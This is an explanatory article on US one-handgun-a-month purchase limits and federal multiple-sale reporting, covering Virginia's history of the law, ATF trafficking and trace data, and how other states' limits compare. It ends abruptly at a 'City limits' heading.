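# One-handgun-a-month laws and multiple handgun sale reporting in the United States

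## What problem were purchase limits and multiple-sale reports meant to solve?

A purchase limit is a law that caps how many guns one person may buy in a set period, most often one handgun in 30 days. Several American states have one. Federal law requires dealers to send the authorities a multiple-sale report when one buyer acquires two or more handguns within five consecutive business days. Legislators meant both rules to curb gun trafficking, the diversion of guns from legal sale into illegal resale or possession. They were concerned about people who buy handguns in bulk where the law is lax and resell them where it is strict.

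### From the factory to the first buyer

A new handgun usually goes from its maker to a distributor, then to a federally licensed dealer, and then to a member of the public. Under the Gun Control Act of 1968, makers must mark each gun with a serial number, gun businesses must have a licence, and licence holders must record every gun that comes in and goes out. The buyer shows the dealer identification and completes Form 4473, which asks whether the gun is for the buyer's own use. The dealer keeps the form and starts a background check, a step Congress added in 1993. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that licenses dealers and traces guns, can ask to see these records and takes them over when a dealer closes.

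The record of who owns a gun can end with that first sale. Federal law requires neither a record nor a background check when an owner who is not in the business of dealing in guns sells one to a friend, through an advertisement or at a gun show. The National Academies' *Interventions Aimed at Illegal Firearm Acquisition*, a chapter of a 2005 review of firearms research, cites an estimate of about 2 million such private sales a year, or 30 to 40 per cent of all gun transactions. State laws varied. Massachusetts required residents to report every transfer to the state police, while neighbouring New Hampshire kept no record of sales between private citizens.

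People with felony convictions cannot pass the background check at a gun shop, and most of them get guns elsewhere. The National Academies chapter summarises a 1991 survey of state prisoners who had used a handgun in their crime, in which only 27 per cent had bought the gun at a shop. But a gun that came from a friend or a street seller may have been bought at a shop only weeks earlier by a straw purchaser, someone who can pass the check and secretly buys for someone else.

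Everytown's *The Supply Side of Violence*, a report from a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, describes a typical case. In April 2023 a man bought four identical 9mm pistols from a sporting-goods shop in Columbia, South Carolina. He paid with cash and a credit card in the name of another man, whose felony conviction barred him from buying guns. Fifteen days later somebody used one of the pistols in a shooting in Boston. The buyer bought 24 guns in such purchases between May 2020 and August 2023, and by January 2024 police had recovered 11 of them in crimes in Massachusetts.

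### Why a trafficker needs local buyers

A trafficker with a clean record who lives in Boston or New York still cannot legally buy handguns in a southern state, because the Gun Control Act bars people from buying handguns outside their home state. Judge Smith set out the three relevant provisions in *Elite Precision Customs L.L.C. v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms, and Explosives* (2026). A private person may not bring home a gun acquired in another state, and may not sell a gun to someone who lives in another state. A licensed dealer may not sell a handgun to a customer from another state, but may sell that customer a rifle or shotgun face to face if the sale complies with both states' laws.

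A buyer can lawfully get a handgun from an out-of-state shop if the shop ships it to a licensed dealer in the buyer's own state, who hands it over, typically for a fee of $30 to $40 in one plaintiff's experience. This is little use to a trafficker, because the sale then goes through a dealer in the strict state and leaves a record there. Unless he is himself a resident of the lax state with a clean record, he needs to recruit one. Recruits cost money and may talk to the police, and a purchase limit means he needs more of them. If a recruit who used to supply ten handguns in an afternoon can now supply only one, the trafficker must find nine more people or wait.

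This part of the law is now unsettled. In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held the bar on handgun sales to out-of-state residents unconstitutional by two to one, with Judge Catharina Haynes dissenting, according to Reason's *Restriction on Handgun Sales to Out-of-State Residents Violates Second Amendment* (2026). If the decision stands, visitors with clean records would have less need to recruit a local buyer in those states, though people who cannot pass the background check would still need one. In *United States of America v. Jeremiah Micah Deare* (2026), decided in November, the Fifth Circuit sent a challenge to the licensing and record-keeping rules back to the trial court without deciding whether the rules are valid.

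### Why guns move from lax states to strict ones

Strict laws make handguns harder to find for people who cannot buy them lawfully, and traffickers profit from the resulting difference in price. The best-known trafficking route follows Interstate 95, the highway along the East Coast. ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Investigations Updates and New Analysis* lists Florida, Georgia, the Carolinas, Virginia and Pennsylvania as the route's source states, where the guns were last sold at retail. The markets are New York, New Jersey, Massachusetts, Maryland, Connecticut, Delaware, Rhode Island and the District of Columbia. Between 2019 and 2023, police in those markets recovered and traced 57,282 crime guns (guns that police suspect someone used in a crime or possessed illegally) from the source states. Virginia's legislature acted in 1993 because of the state's part in supplying this route.

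Good evidence on street prices is scarce, and some of it suggests that guns cost less on the street than in shops. In a survey of juvenile inmates cited in the National Academies chapter, 61 per cent of those who had bought from a shop paid more than $100, compared with 30 per cent of those who had bought from an informal source. The street guns may have been older or worse, but the chapter doesn't settle whether they were. A premium for new pistols in a city with strict gun laws is mostly inferred from people taking the trouble to carry them there.

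In the following illustration, only the purchase price comes from a real case. Everytown describes an unlicensed seller in Alabama who bought 224 handguns from one shop in 11 months for roughly $90,000, or about $400 each. Suppose a trafficker has a straw purchaser buy ten pistols at $400 each, pays the purchaser $50 a pistol, spends $300 on the drive to New York and sells each pistol for $800. He takes in $8,000, spends $4,800 and clears $3,200. His profit on a trip with *n* pistols is $350*n* − $300, which falls to $50 if he carries only one.

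A purchase limit doesn't change the price gap, but it makes *n* harder to raise. The trafficker can still fill the car by hiring ten buyers or by having one buyer stockpile for ten months, and on these figures neither plan costs him more money. But hiring ten buyers means ten people know what he is doing, and stockpiling delays his sales and ties up his money in unsold guns.

### How ATF traces a gun

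Much of the evidence on these flows comes from traces, which are searches of sales records that link a recovered gun to its last known retail purchaser. The United States has no national register of gun owners, so ATF has to follow each gun through the businesses that handled it. Police send ATF the make, model and serial number. ATF then asks the maker or importer where the gun went and follows it to the shop, which looks up the buyer. If the owner later sold the gun to a second licensed dealer, ATF can sometimes find the next buyer too.

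Police asked for 1,922,577 traces between 2017 and 2021, and ATF found a purchaser for 77 per cent of the guns, according to ATF's *Crime Guns Recovered and Traced Within the United States and Its Territories* (2024). Most of the other traces failed because police sent incomplete details, the dealer's record was missing, the gun was too old, or someone had ground off the serial number. Traces succeeded less often in some states with strict gun laws, at 66 per cent in New York against 84 per cent in Georgia, so many guns have no known origin in the places that receive trafficked guns. In 58 per cent of successful traces, the purchaser and the person found with the gun were different people, and the trace doesn't show how the gun passed between them.

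Time-to-crime is the time between a gun's last known retail sale and its recovery by police. A short time-to-crime suggests trafficking. For example, a pistol recovered in Boston 15 days after its sale in South Carolina is unlikely to have passed through a series of owners. About a quarter of the guns that ATF traced to a purchaser had a time-to-crime under one year, and 46 per cent were under three years, the usual threshold for suspicion.

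Time-to-crime is only a rough signal of trafficking, though. Guns that police found on the original purchaser had a median time-to-crime of 1.1 years, against 3.4 years for guns found on someone else, so some of the guns with the shortest times had never changed hands. By ATF's counts, guns found on the original purchaser make up about 18 per cent of all those recovered within three years of sale. Everytown treats every gun recovered within three years as trafficked, which inflates its estimate of 1.27 million trafficked guns since 2017. A boom in gun sales also shortens time-to-crime. The share of guns recovered within a year of sale rose from 20 per cent in 2019 to 32 per cent in 2021, after manufacture and imports had climbed.

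Researchers have used time-to-crime to debate whether out-of-state crime guns were trafficked or moved with their owners. The criminologist Gary Kleck pointed out that 9.4 per cent of Americans moved to another state between 1985 and 1990, and that some took guns with them. Philip Cook and Anthony Braga examined out-of-state handguns in cities with tight controls and concluded that they arrived directly after the retail sale. The National Academies chapter mostly supports Cook and Braga, since migration does not explain the large differences between states or the surplus of new guns. The later Interstate 95 figures support the trafficking explanation less clearly. Only 17 per cent of those 57,282 guns had a time-to-crime under one year, a smaller share than among traced guns nationally, so the total probably includes many that travelled slowly, with their owners or through several sales or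 transfers.

ATF warns that traced guns are also not a random sample of the guns that criminals use. Police may request a trace for any investigative reason, they do not trace every gun used in a crime, and some of the guns they trace were not involved in one. About 9 per cent of the 2.3 million guns traced from 2019 to 2023 were listed as "found firearm". A rise in the number of guns recovered in New York and traced to Virginia could mean more trafficking, or only that New York's police had begun to trace more of the guns they seized. Where a police force has a comprehensive tracing policy, ATF accepts the results as representative of offenders' guns in that place, so a study based on such cities is more reliable.

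### What ATF found in its trafficking cases

Trafficking investigations can show what happened to guns between their first retail sale and their recovery by police, which traces do not. ATF surveyed its agents about 9,708 investigations that they opened between 2017 and 2021 and closed by March 2023. The agents could give the number of guns involved in 7,779 of them, for a total of 229,686.

| Channel | Share of cases | Guns | Average guns per case |
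|---|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed dealing by a private person | 40.7% | 68,388 | 20.1 |
| Straw purchase | 39.5% | 37,749 | 11.4 |
| Theft from a licensed dealer | 17.3% | 20,202 | 13.9 |
| Theft from private persons | 7.9% | 9,319 | 14.0 |
| Gun shows, flea markets and auctions | 3.0% | 14,775 | 59.1 |
| Corrupt licensed dealer | 1.6% | 7,795 | 57.3 |

The shares refer to the 8,373 cases in which agents could name a channel, and one case may fall under several. Unlike a straw purchaser, an unlicensed dealer buys guns without a particular customer in mind. Either may start with an ordinary purchase from a licensed dealer, which a rule on bulk buying can cover, but such a rule doesn't apply to theft.

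The overall average was 29.5 guns per case and the median was four. ATF's *Summary and Conclusions* gives the average as 16, which fits a smaller count of 126,575 guns that ATF sorted by type. The averages by channel probably rest on that smaller count too, so it would be unwise to compare them with the total of 229,686. A few very large cases raise that total. While 57 per cent of cases involved five guns or fewer, 55 investigations, under 1 per cent, accounted for 59 per cent of the guns. Some of the items agents seized in this period were silencers, homemade guns and devices that turn a pistol into a machine gun, which federal law counts as firearms but a limit on handgun purchases does not affect.

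Straw purchasers seem to have worked on a larger scale when these laws were new. In ATF's earlier study of 1,530 investigations from 1996 to 1998, as reported in the National Academies chapter, cases with straw purchasers averaged 37 guns. ATF cautions that the two studies differ in method, but if the drop from 37 to 11 is even roughly right, a purchase limit has less bulk buying to prevent today than it had in the 1990s. Trafficking between states, the particular target of these rules, was also less common in the recent cases (32 per cent) than trafficking within one state (56 per cent). These figures cover only the cases that agents found, and someone who buys 14 pistols in one visit is easier to notice than someone who buys one a month.

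### Forbidding the purchase or reporting it

Both rules apply at the licensed dealer's counter, the one place where the trafficker or a recruit must show identification and sign a form. Under a limit of one handgun in 30 days, the shop in Columbia could have sold the man only one of the four pistols. The federal reporting rule let the shop sell him all four but required it to report the sale to the authorities, with his name and details of the guns.

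A purchase limit can work without an investigation, but dealers need some way to learn what a customer has bought elsewhere, and the limit applies to collectors as well as traffickers. A report places almost no burden on a lawful buyer, but it stops a gun only if an investigator reads it and acts in time, and in this case there were 15 days between the sale and the shooting. The effect of a limit also depends on timing, because the same man's 24 guns, spread evenly over more than three years, would have come to fewer than one a month.

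## What did Virginia enact, repeal and restore?

Virginia limited handgun purchases to one every 30 days in 1993, repealed the limit in 2012, and restored it in July 2020. The restored law is closer to the weakened version repealed in 2012 than to the one Governor L. Douglas Wilder signed in 1993, mainly because it exempts people with concealed handgun permits.

### Wilder's campaign in 1993

The General Assembly, Virginia's legislature, rejected a purchase limit in 1992. Governor Wilder, a Democrat nearing the end of his term, made passing one his priority for the 1993 session. He argued that lax laws had made Virginia the main source of handguns for criminals in Washington and New York. Time reported during the debate that up to a quarter of New York City's handguns came from Virginia, and that black-market professionals were buying them by the dozen. According to police accounts in The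 Roanoke Times, drug dealers from northeastern cities recruited Virginians without criminal records to buy handguns for them.

"As many as a quarter" is a loose figure, and it describes only the guns that police managed to trace, not all the guns in a city. NRA-ILA (1999), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, disputed Wilder's claim, citing crime data from 1992. In 2012 a Democratic state senator, David Marsden, made a stronger claim, telling colleagues that 20 years earlier most homicides in New York had involved guns from Virginia. The 1993 figure doesn't support that. It is much easier to believe that Virginia was a large supplier than that it supplied most of New York's murder weapons.

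Members of both parties supported the bill. Don Beyer, then lieutenant governor, recalled in Connection Newspapers' *Guns from the South* that its backers wanted to stop gun-running without infringing the Second Amendment. Republican supporters included Bob McDonnell, then a delegate from Virginia Beach, who later signed the repeal as governor. When Wilder signed the limit, he said it would end Virginia's reputation as "the gunrunning capital of America".

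### How the limit works at the counter

The limit is a subsection of the Code of Virginia's section on background checks, *Criminal history record information check required for the transfer of certain firearms*. Its core wording is nearly identical to the version in force in 2010, which appears in a failed repeal bill, LegiScan's *Handguns; repeals one-gun-a-month limitation* (2009). Both versions make it an offence for anyone except a licensed dealer to purchase more than one handgun "within any 30-day period", and neither counts rifles or shotguns toward the limit.

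The 30-day period starts with each purchase, not with the calendar month, so someone who buys a pistol on June 30 cannot buy another on July 1.

The State Police, rather than the dealer, check whether a buyer has bought another handgun in the previous 30 days. The buyer fills in a state form that includes the number of guns in each category, and the dealer sends these details to the State Police online or by telephone. The police also check for anything that bars the buyer from having a gun, then approve or refuse the sale.

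The police may keep the details of an approved buyer's check for only 30 days, just long enough to apply the limit, but may keep records of multiple-handgun transactions for 12 months. They may also keep a log for 12 months, but it contains only the buyer's name, the dealer, the approval number and the date. If someone buys one handgun every five weeks, the police can therefore see when and where he bought them over the past year, but they have no lasting list of what he bought.

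The count also starts from the dealer's request for a check, before the sale is complete. A customer who passes the check and then decides not to buy still appears in the record as a buyer until someone corrects it. The Virginia Administrative Code's *Regulations Governing Purchases of Handguns within a 30-Day Period* (2020) therefore require the dealer to report an abandoned sale by the end of the next business day.

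If the police have not answered by the end of the dealer's fifth business day, the dealer may complete the sale. In 2010 the dealer had to wait only until the end of the next business day.

Breaking the limit is a Class 1 misdemeanour, which carries up to 12 months in jail, a fine of up to $2,500, or both, according to the Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026). A dealer who wilfully sells in violation of the section commits a felony. Virginia punishes trafficking more heavily. Buying even one gun with intent to pass it to someone barred from having it is a felony with a mandatory minimum of one year in prison, which rises to five years for more than one gun. A prosecutor has to prove that intent, but can prove a breach of the purchase limit with little more than two sales records dated less than 30 days apart.

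### The certificate for larger purchases

Virginia's rule has always had an exception for people with a reason to buy several handguns at once. The buyer applies to the State Police for a certificate and states under oath how many handguns he wants, of what type, and why. The code sets no maximum number and gives examples of acceptable reasons, including lawful business or personal use, collecting, and bulk purchases from estate sales.

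The applicant must deliver the form in person to the State Police headquarters in Richmond or a regional office. The State Police then run what the code calls an enhanced background check. They search national, state and local records, and ask local police wherever the applicant has lived in the past five years about anything that would make the purchase illegal. An applicant who plans to pass a gun on to someone else must name the recipient, and the State Police check that person too. They may also question the applicant and others to check that the application is honest.

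An approved applicant gets a certificate for a specified number and type of handguns, valid for seven days. The buyer surrenders it to the dealer, who keeps it for at least two years. If the police reject an application, the applicant can appeal to the head of the force, who must answer within five business days.

Unlike the federal reporting rule, this process has the police investigate a bulk purchase before the sale. A straw purchaser could still lie on the application, but few are likely to, because they would have to do so under oath and give the police their name, a purpose and a list of guns before buying any of them.

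### What the exemptions did to the rule

By 2010 the limit had ten exemptions. Several cover law-enforcement agencies, prisons and jails, and licensed private security companies. Others let a person replace a lost or stolen handgun at once by providing a copy of the police report, or trade in one handgun for another once a day. Antique guns are also exempt. Separately, exchanging a recently bought handgun at the shop that sold it does not count as a purchase.

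Exemptions added in 2004 and 2005 changed the character of the law. In 2004 the legislature passed House Bill 404, which Governor Mark Warner, a Democrat, signed. The bill exempted holders of valid Virginia concealed-carry permits and purchases in certain private sales from the limit, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Crimes and Offenses Generally* (2004). NRA-ILA (2004) welcomed the bill as part of a landmark year. In 2005 legislators also exempted individual police officers and sheriff's deputies.

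The private-sale exemption applies only when the seller trades occasionally to improve a personal collection of curios or relics, or is selling off such a collection. Read literally, it does not cover a pistol bought from a neighbour who collects nothing, so that purchase counts towards the limit. But the police will learn of the sale only if someone runs a background check, and checks on private sales had lapsed by 2026, when the Governor of Virginia proposed amendments directing the State Police to resume them.

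The permit exemption matters much more, because a permit mostly requires a clean record, which a straw purchaser already has. There is a sensible case for the exemption, since permit holders have also applied to a court and, under another 2004 law, shown competence with a handgun. But under the 2004 rules a court had 45 days to decide an application, and a permit lasted five years, so a recruit willing to take a course and wait a few weeks could then buy without limit for years. The exemption largely removed the rule for an organised ring that planned ahead, though the rule still applied to recruits whom traffickers picked up casually.

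It is less clear how many ordinary buyers this freed from the limit. *Purchasing multiple handguns in Virginia*, a post by the lawyer John Pierce, says the permit exemption covers most gun owners but gives no count. Politicians on both sides of the repeal agreed that the exemptions had seriously weakened the law. Plum (2017), a Democratic delegate who had voted for the limit, wrote in *Virginia's Reputation as Gun-Running State Continues* that he then watched gun-rights supporters pass "exemption after exemption". Scott Lingamfelter, the delegate who led the repeal, argued that the exceptions had "neutered" the law's rationale.

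### The repeal of 2012

Lingamfelter's 2010 repeal bill passed the House of Delegates, the lower chamber, but died in a Senate committee. In 2012 the House passed his new bill by 66 votes to 32, and the Senate voted for repeal by 21 to 19 on 6 February. The Washington Times (2012) reported that the Republican majority leader, Thomas Norment, joined 18 Democrats in opposing repeal. Creigh Deeds and John Edwards, Democrats who represented rural areas, cast the deciding votes for it. McDonnell signed the repeal on 28 February, and it took effect on 1 July.

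Opponents warned that traffickers would come back. Richard Saslaw, the Senate's Democratic leader, said that a person who had bought one handgun a month since the law began would own about 240, which he thought was enough for anybody. Families of people killed in the 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech asked McDonnell to veto the repeal. According to a second report in The Washington Times (2012), a poll by Christopher Newport University and the *Richmond Times-Dispatch* found that 66 per cent of voters opposed it.

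Supporters of repeal made three main arguments. The NRA objected in principle to rationing a constitutional right, and held that the limit burdened only people who obeyed it. Lingamfelter and others pointed to the law's exemptions. McDonnell said he had changed his mind since 1993 because of better technology and new background check requirements.

McDonnell's argument is the weakest of the three. Virginia's instant check began on 1 November 1989, more than three years before the limit, according to the State Police's *Virginia Firearms Transaction Program*. Legislators adopted the limit in 1993 because traffickers were getting round the checks by using buyers who could pass them. The federal check system, which Virginia added in November 1998, gave the police more records to search for a disqualifying conviction or order, but it did not stop a buyer with no such record from buying 12 pistols.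 Better tracing helps only after police have recovered a gun. Better computers, if anything, made the limit easier to enforce, because they let the police compare purchases across shops.

The argument from exemptions was stronger. The rule was hard to defend as it stood, because a determined trafficker could avoid it with a permit while an occasional buyer without one had to wait. But that was equally a reason to remove the permit exemption, and the limit's supporters did not have the votes for that.

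### The return in 2020

In March 2017, a New York indictment charged 24 people, 22 of them from Virginia, with trafficking guns bought in Virginia, and Governor Terry McAuliffe called for restoring the limit. The Republican legislature did not act. McAuliffe's successor, Ralph Northam, proposed a limit again in 2019 after a mass shooting in Virginia Beach. NRA-ILA's *Oppose Firearms Rationing* argued that a monthly limit would not have stopped the killer, who had bought his two handguns in 2016 and 2018. That is correct, but supporters' main argument for the law was about trafficking.

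Democrats won control of the legislature in November 2019 and then passed two identical bills, Senate Bill 69 and House Bill 812. The House first voted 53 to 47 for a stricter version of its bill, which did not exempt permit holders or private sales, according to the successive summaries in Plural Policy's *Handguns; limitation on purchases, penalty* (2020). That version would have nearly restored the pre-2004 law. The two chambers then rejected each other's wording, and a conference committee settled the text. The committee included Deeds, who had voted for repeal eight years earlier. The compromise exempted both permit holders and private sales.

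Even so, the Senate approved both bills by only 21 to 19, and the House by 52 to 47 and 51 to 48. Northam signed them on 9 April 2020, and the limit returned on 1 July. All six sponsors of the Senate bill were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Handguns; limitation on purchases, penalty* (2020), so the cross-party support of 1993 had mostly disappeared.

| | 1993 to mid-2004 | At repeal in 2012 | Since July 2020 |
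|---|---|---|---|
| Basic limit | One handgun in 30 days | Same | Same |
| Concealed-carry permit holders | Limited | Exempt | Exempt |
| Collectors' private sales | Limited | Exempt | Exempt |
| Individual police officers | Limited | Exempt | Exempt |

GunsAmerica Digest's *Virginia Handgun Purchasing Limit Confuses, Leading to 1,100 Denials* (2020), from a gun-trade site, reported that the State Police refused about 1,800 sales in July 2020, the new limit's first month. Of these, 1,102 were refused because of the limit and 142 because of criminal records. Many customers had bought a handgun in June and assumed that the count restarted on 1 July. Others had started a purchase at one shop, left without the gun and tried again elsewhere, or had cancelled a sale that the police still had on file.

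These refusals show that the police can spot a second purchase at a different shop. They also suggest that the exemptions still left some buyers subject to the limit, since a buyer with a permit would not have been refused. The 1,102 refused purchases were not necessarily trafficking attempts, and the dealers in the report thought that most of these customers had simply misunderstood the law.

### Attempts to change it since

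In 2026 a Republican bill, House Bill 1427, would have repealed the limit again. A House subcommittee voted 7 to 3 against advancing it, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *Handguns; limitation on purchases, exemption* (2026), and the bill failed the same month. Two other bills, which would have required a permit before any gun purchase, would also have ended the exemption for concealed-carry permit holders. Both had dropped that part by February, according to *VCDL Legislative Update at Crossover* (2026) from the Virginia Citizens Defense League, a gun-rights group that opposed them. The legislature amended the surrounding section in 2026, but the text in force that July kept the limit and all ten exemptions.

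No one seems to have challenged the limit itself in court. When the US Justice Department sued Virginia in July 2026, it challenged a new ban on selling AR-15-style rifles and other "assault firearms" (JURIST, *US Justice Department sues Virginia, California over firearm restrictions*, 2026).

### Three purchases under the present text

Suppose a Virginia resident with a clean record, no carry permit and no certificate tries to buy one ordinary handgun at each of three shops, on 20 August, 10 September and 25 September 2026. He has bought no other handgun that summer.

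The purchase on 20 August is lawful, but the one on 10 September is not, because it comes only 21 days later, even though it is in a different month and at a different shop. If the State Police refuse that sale, the purchase on 25 September is lawful, because it comes 36 days after his only earlier purchase. But if he had bought the second gun on 10 September anyway, say from a neighbour who ran no check, the purchase on 25 September would also break the limit, because it would come only 15 days later.

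With a carry permit, he could lawfully buy all three guns, even on the same day. Without one, he could still buy the second gun on 10 September if he had a State Police certificate issued within the previous seven days. If on 10 September he instead exchanged the first pistol for another at the shop where he bought it, the exchange would not count as a purchase, and he could still buy a handgun on 25 September.

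The only doubtful date is 19 September, 30 days after the first purchase. If 20 August is day one, the 30-day period has ended by then. If the police count back 30 days from 19 September, they reach 20 August, and the first purchase still falls within the period. In 2020 a gun-shop owner complained that buyers had to wait an extra day after a 30-day month, which suggests that the police use the stricter count, so a careful buyer would wait until 20 September.

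## How do the limits in other states differ?

Four other states limit how many guns a person may buy in a month: California, Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey. New York City has its own, stricter limit. *Bulk Gun Purchases*, a guide from Giffords, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, compares these rules. They differ in which guns they count, how many they allow and who counts the purchases.

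Most of these places, namely Maryland, New Jersey, Connecticut and New York City, are where guns trafficked along Interstate 95 end up. Their limits don't apply to guns bought in other states, such as Georgia. Of the six source states that ATF lists for the route, only Virginia has a purchase limit. A limit in a destination state can still hinder someone who buys in bulk to resell within that state, which was the more common pattern in ATF's recent cases.

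### From South Carolina to Connecticut

South Carolina adopted a limit of one handgun in 30 days in 1975, 18 years before Virginia and for much the same reason. According to a 2000 NRA-ILA account, a network television report had portrayed the state as the main source of handguns used in crime in New York City. South Carolina repealed its limit in 2004, the year Virginia exempted permit holders. The limit therefore did not apply when the shop in Columbia sold four pistols to one man in 2023.

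After Virginia, Maryland adopted a limit in 1996, California passed its first in 1999, New Jersey adopted one in 2009, and Connecticut did so in 2023. The table shows the rules as of late 2026, with Virginia's for comparison. It also includes the District of Columbia's rule, which a federal appeals court struck down in 2015.

| Place | Guns counted | Number allowed | Period | Exemptions | Who keeps the count |
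|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Handguns | One | 30 days | Carry-permit holders, collectors' private sales, buyers with a State Police certificate, others | State Police |
| Maryland | Handguns and assault weapons | One | 30 days | Replacement of a lost or stolen gun; extra purchases that the State Police approve | State Police |
| California | All firearms | Three | 30 days | Police, security firms, film companies, licensed collectors, some estate transfers, others | California Department of Justice |
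| New Jersey | Handguns | One, and one per permit | 30 days | Limited exceptions | Permit authorities; sellers keep copies of permits |
| Connecticut | Handguns | Three | One month | Giffords names none | A state agency |
| New York City | All firearms | One handgun and one rifle or shotgun | 90 days | Giffords names none | The authority that licensed the buyer |
| District of Columbia (struck down) | Handguns presented for registration | One | 30 days | New residents | Chief of Police |

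Two of the surviving rules are before the courts. In New Jersey, both sides have asked a federal judge to decide the case without a trial, and they were still filing briefs on 23 November 2026, according to the case page for Firearms Policy Coalition's *Struck v. Davenport*. New York City's rule is also still in force. Charles (2026) reported in *The City That Loves Violating Gun Rights Just Hit a Major Legal Snag* that a federal appeals court revived a challenge to the rule that month but did not strike the rule down.

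### California's changes of course

California's first limit took effect on 1 January 2000 and covered handguns. The legislature later added semiautomatic centrefire rifles. From 1 January 2024 the limit applied to every kind of firearm, including finished and unfinished frames and receivers, the core parts around which a gun is built. A year later it also covered private sales, according to Giffords' *Multiple Purchases and Sales of Firearms in California*. The limit was then one firearm of any kind in 30 days.

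In June 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, struck down the rule, as ABA Journal's *California's 1-gun-per-month law has no 'historical twin' or even cousin* reported. The legislature responded by raising the limit to three firearms in 30 days through Assembly Bill 1078, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that October. The new limit began on 1 April 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *New and Amended Firearms/Weapons Laws* (2026).

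Everytown and Giffords' law centre both supported the bill, which tripled the number of guns a Californian could buy in a month, and Gun Owners of California opposed it, according to the California Senate Public Safety Committee's *AB 1078*, an analysis for legislators. The bill also changed the rules on carrying guns, so neither side's position was necessarily about the three-gun limit. But the stricter rule had already lost in court, so supporters of a limit had good reason to prefer a looser one to none. A 2025 press release from Assemblymember Marc Berman's office, *Governor Signs Berman Bill to Improve California’s Nation-Leading Firearm Laws*, still gave the limit's purpose as preventing trafficking.

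### Which guns, and how many

Most of the limits cover only handguns, which suits the traffic into northeastern cities. This suits California less well, because Mexican cartels favour rifles and a handgun-only limit would let a buyer near the border buy any number of rifles at once. Counting frames and receivers closes another gap, because a person can buy those parts and finish the guns at home. But a broader rule also restricts more people who don't intend to resell, such as a hunter who wants a rifle and a shotgun before the season starts.

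A trafficker who recruits buyers to get ten pistols in one day needs ten recruits under Maryland's limit but only four under California's or Connecticut's. Over a year, a single buyer can collect about 12 handguns in Maryland, 36 in California and four in New York City.

A cap of three handguns a month barely affects the typical trafficking case, because the median ATF trafficking case involved four guns. Under California's limit, one person could get four handguns in about 30 days by buying three at once and the fourth a month later. The same purchases would take about 90 days in Maryland and 270 in New York City. A cap of three still blocks the very large purchases that account for most of the guns in ATF's cases.

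New York City's rule would slow a trafficker most, but it is less clear how many lawful buyers it delays. According to the legal blog post *Gun dealer has standing to challenge City's "brick and mortar" requirement* (2026), a dealer's challenge to the rule failed in January 2026 because he could not identify a customer in the city who would buy more than one gun in 90 days. That is only one dealer's evidence. The challenge that the appeals court revived in November is a separate case that was already under way.

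### Exemptions

California's limit has many exemptions, but it lacks the one that did most to weaken Virginia's law, for holders of concealed-carry licences. A straw purchaser in California therefore can't escape the limit by getting a carry licence. Giffords mentions the carry-licence exemption only for Virginia. The current California statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, exempts police agencies, full-time officers who carry a gun at work, licensed security companies, and film and theatre productions. It also exempts collectors who hold both a federal collector's licence and a state certificate of eligibility, and people replacing a gun they have reported lost or stolen.

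Maryland's exceptions are similar to Virginia's. The head of the State Police can approve the purchase of more than one handgun in 30 days, but only in limited circumstances. An owner who needs to replace a lost or stolen gun immediately can do so with a copy of the police report, according to Giffords Law Center's *Bulk Gun Purchases in Maryland* (2024).

### Who keeps the count

Someone who buys a pistol in the morning would probably break the limit by buying another at a different shop that afternoon, but the second dealer's own records don't show the first purchase. Whether the second sale goes ahead depends on what information the state can give the dealer.

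In California, a buyer commits an offence by applying for more guns than the limit allows, even if he never receives them. A separate section covers delivery. Under the one-a-month version, a dealer could not deliver a gun once the California Department of Justice had notified him that the buyer had applied for another in the previous 30 days. The 2025 act amended both that section and the limit. Because the department informs the dealer, he doesn't have to investigate the customer or guess at his motives. Virginia's State Police do the same job through the background check.

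Giffords also lists Connecticut as a state where an agency keeps purchase records and must check them before a sale. It does not list Maryland, although the Maryland State Police process an application for each handgun sale and so have the records they would need to count a buyer's purchases.

New Jersey requires a buyer to get a separate permit for each handgun before buying it. He can get the permit only after a background check, and he presents it to the seller, who keeps a copy. The statute, as quoted in NRA-ILA's *NRA Files Legal Challenge to New Jersey’s “One-Gun-A-Month” Law* (2025), allows one handgun on each permit and "no more than one handgun" in any 30-day period. A straw purchaser who wants ten pistols has to apply for ten permits, which alerts the authorities before he has bought anything. The 30-day rule stops someone who already holds several permits from using them all at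 once.

The permit alone doesn't enforce the 30-day limit. It shows a dealer that the customer may buy a handgun, but not whether he used another permit elsewhere the day before. New Jersey forbids dealers only from knowingly delivering a second handgun within 30 days, so a dealer who doesn't know about the earlier sale commits no offence. The buyer can get the second handgun unless the background check reveals that sale.

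New York City combines the two methods. Every buyer must have a licence, and before each sale the seller must ask the authority that issued it to check its records for any other firearm the buyer has bought in the past 90 days.

A limit with neither a central record nor permits would depend on each dealer's memory of his own customers. A buyer who was refused ten pistols by one dealer could still buy one from each of ten dealers. The federal multiple-sale report has the same gap because dealers report only their own sales. Prosecutors could still use such a limit to add a charge once police had traced several guns to the same buyer, but the guns would already be in circulation.

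### Counting private sales

Even a good central record undercounts purchases if it leaves out private sales. Someone could buy one pistol from a shop and four more from private owners in the same week, and the state would record only one purchase. To prevent this, a legislature has to apply the limit to private purchases and make sure that whoever keeps the count receives a record of them. For years, California and Virginia each did only one of these.

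California's earlier statute exempted private sales from the limit, even though a licensed dealer processed the paperwork for them, as Public.Law's *CA Penal Code Section 27535* shows. A buyer could therefore acquire ten handguns from ten private owners through a dealer without violating the limit. The present law exempts private sales only in narrow cases, such as when a court has ordered the seller to give up all his guns or when an estate passes guns to the heirs.

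Virginia has had the reverse problem. Its limit applies to most private purchases, but the police often have no record of them.

Maryland's ban on excess sales applies to private sellers as well as dealers, and Giffords names no other state where this is so. In New Jersey, the buyer must have a permit for each handgun and may buy only one in 30 days, whether the seller is a dealer or a private owner. If a private owner ignores the permit rule, there is no copy of the permit, and the count misses the sale. Giffords describes Connecticut's cap on purchases but does not explain how it applies to sales between private individuals.

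The District of Columbia limited handgun registrations instead of sales. A resident could register only one handgun in 30 days, whether it came from a shop, a friend or another state. The rule therefore needed an exception for people moving to the city with handguns they already owned, which Giffords Law Center's *Bulk Gun Purchases in Washington DC* (2024) describes. The limit was weaker against trafficking than it appears, because the District is a market for trafficked guns and people who buy them illegally will not register them.

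### City limits

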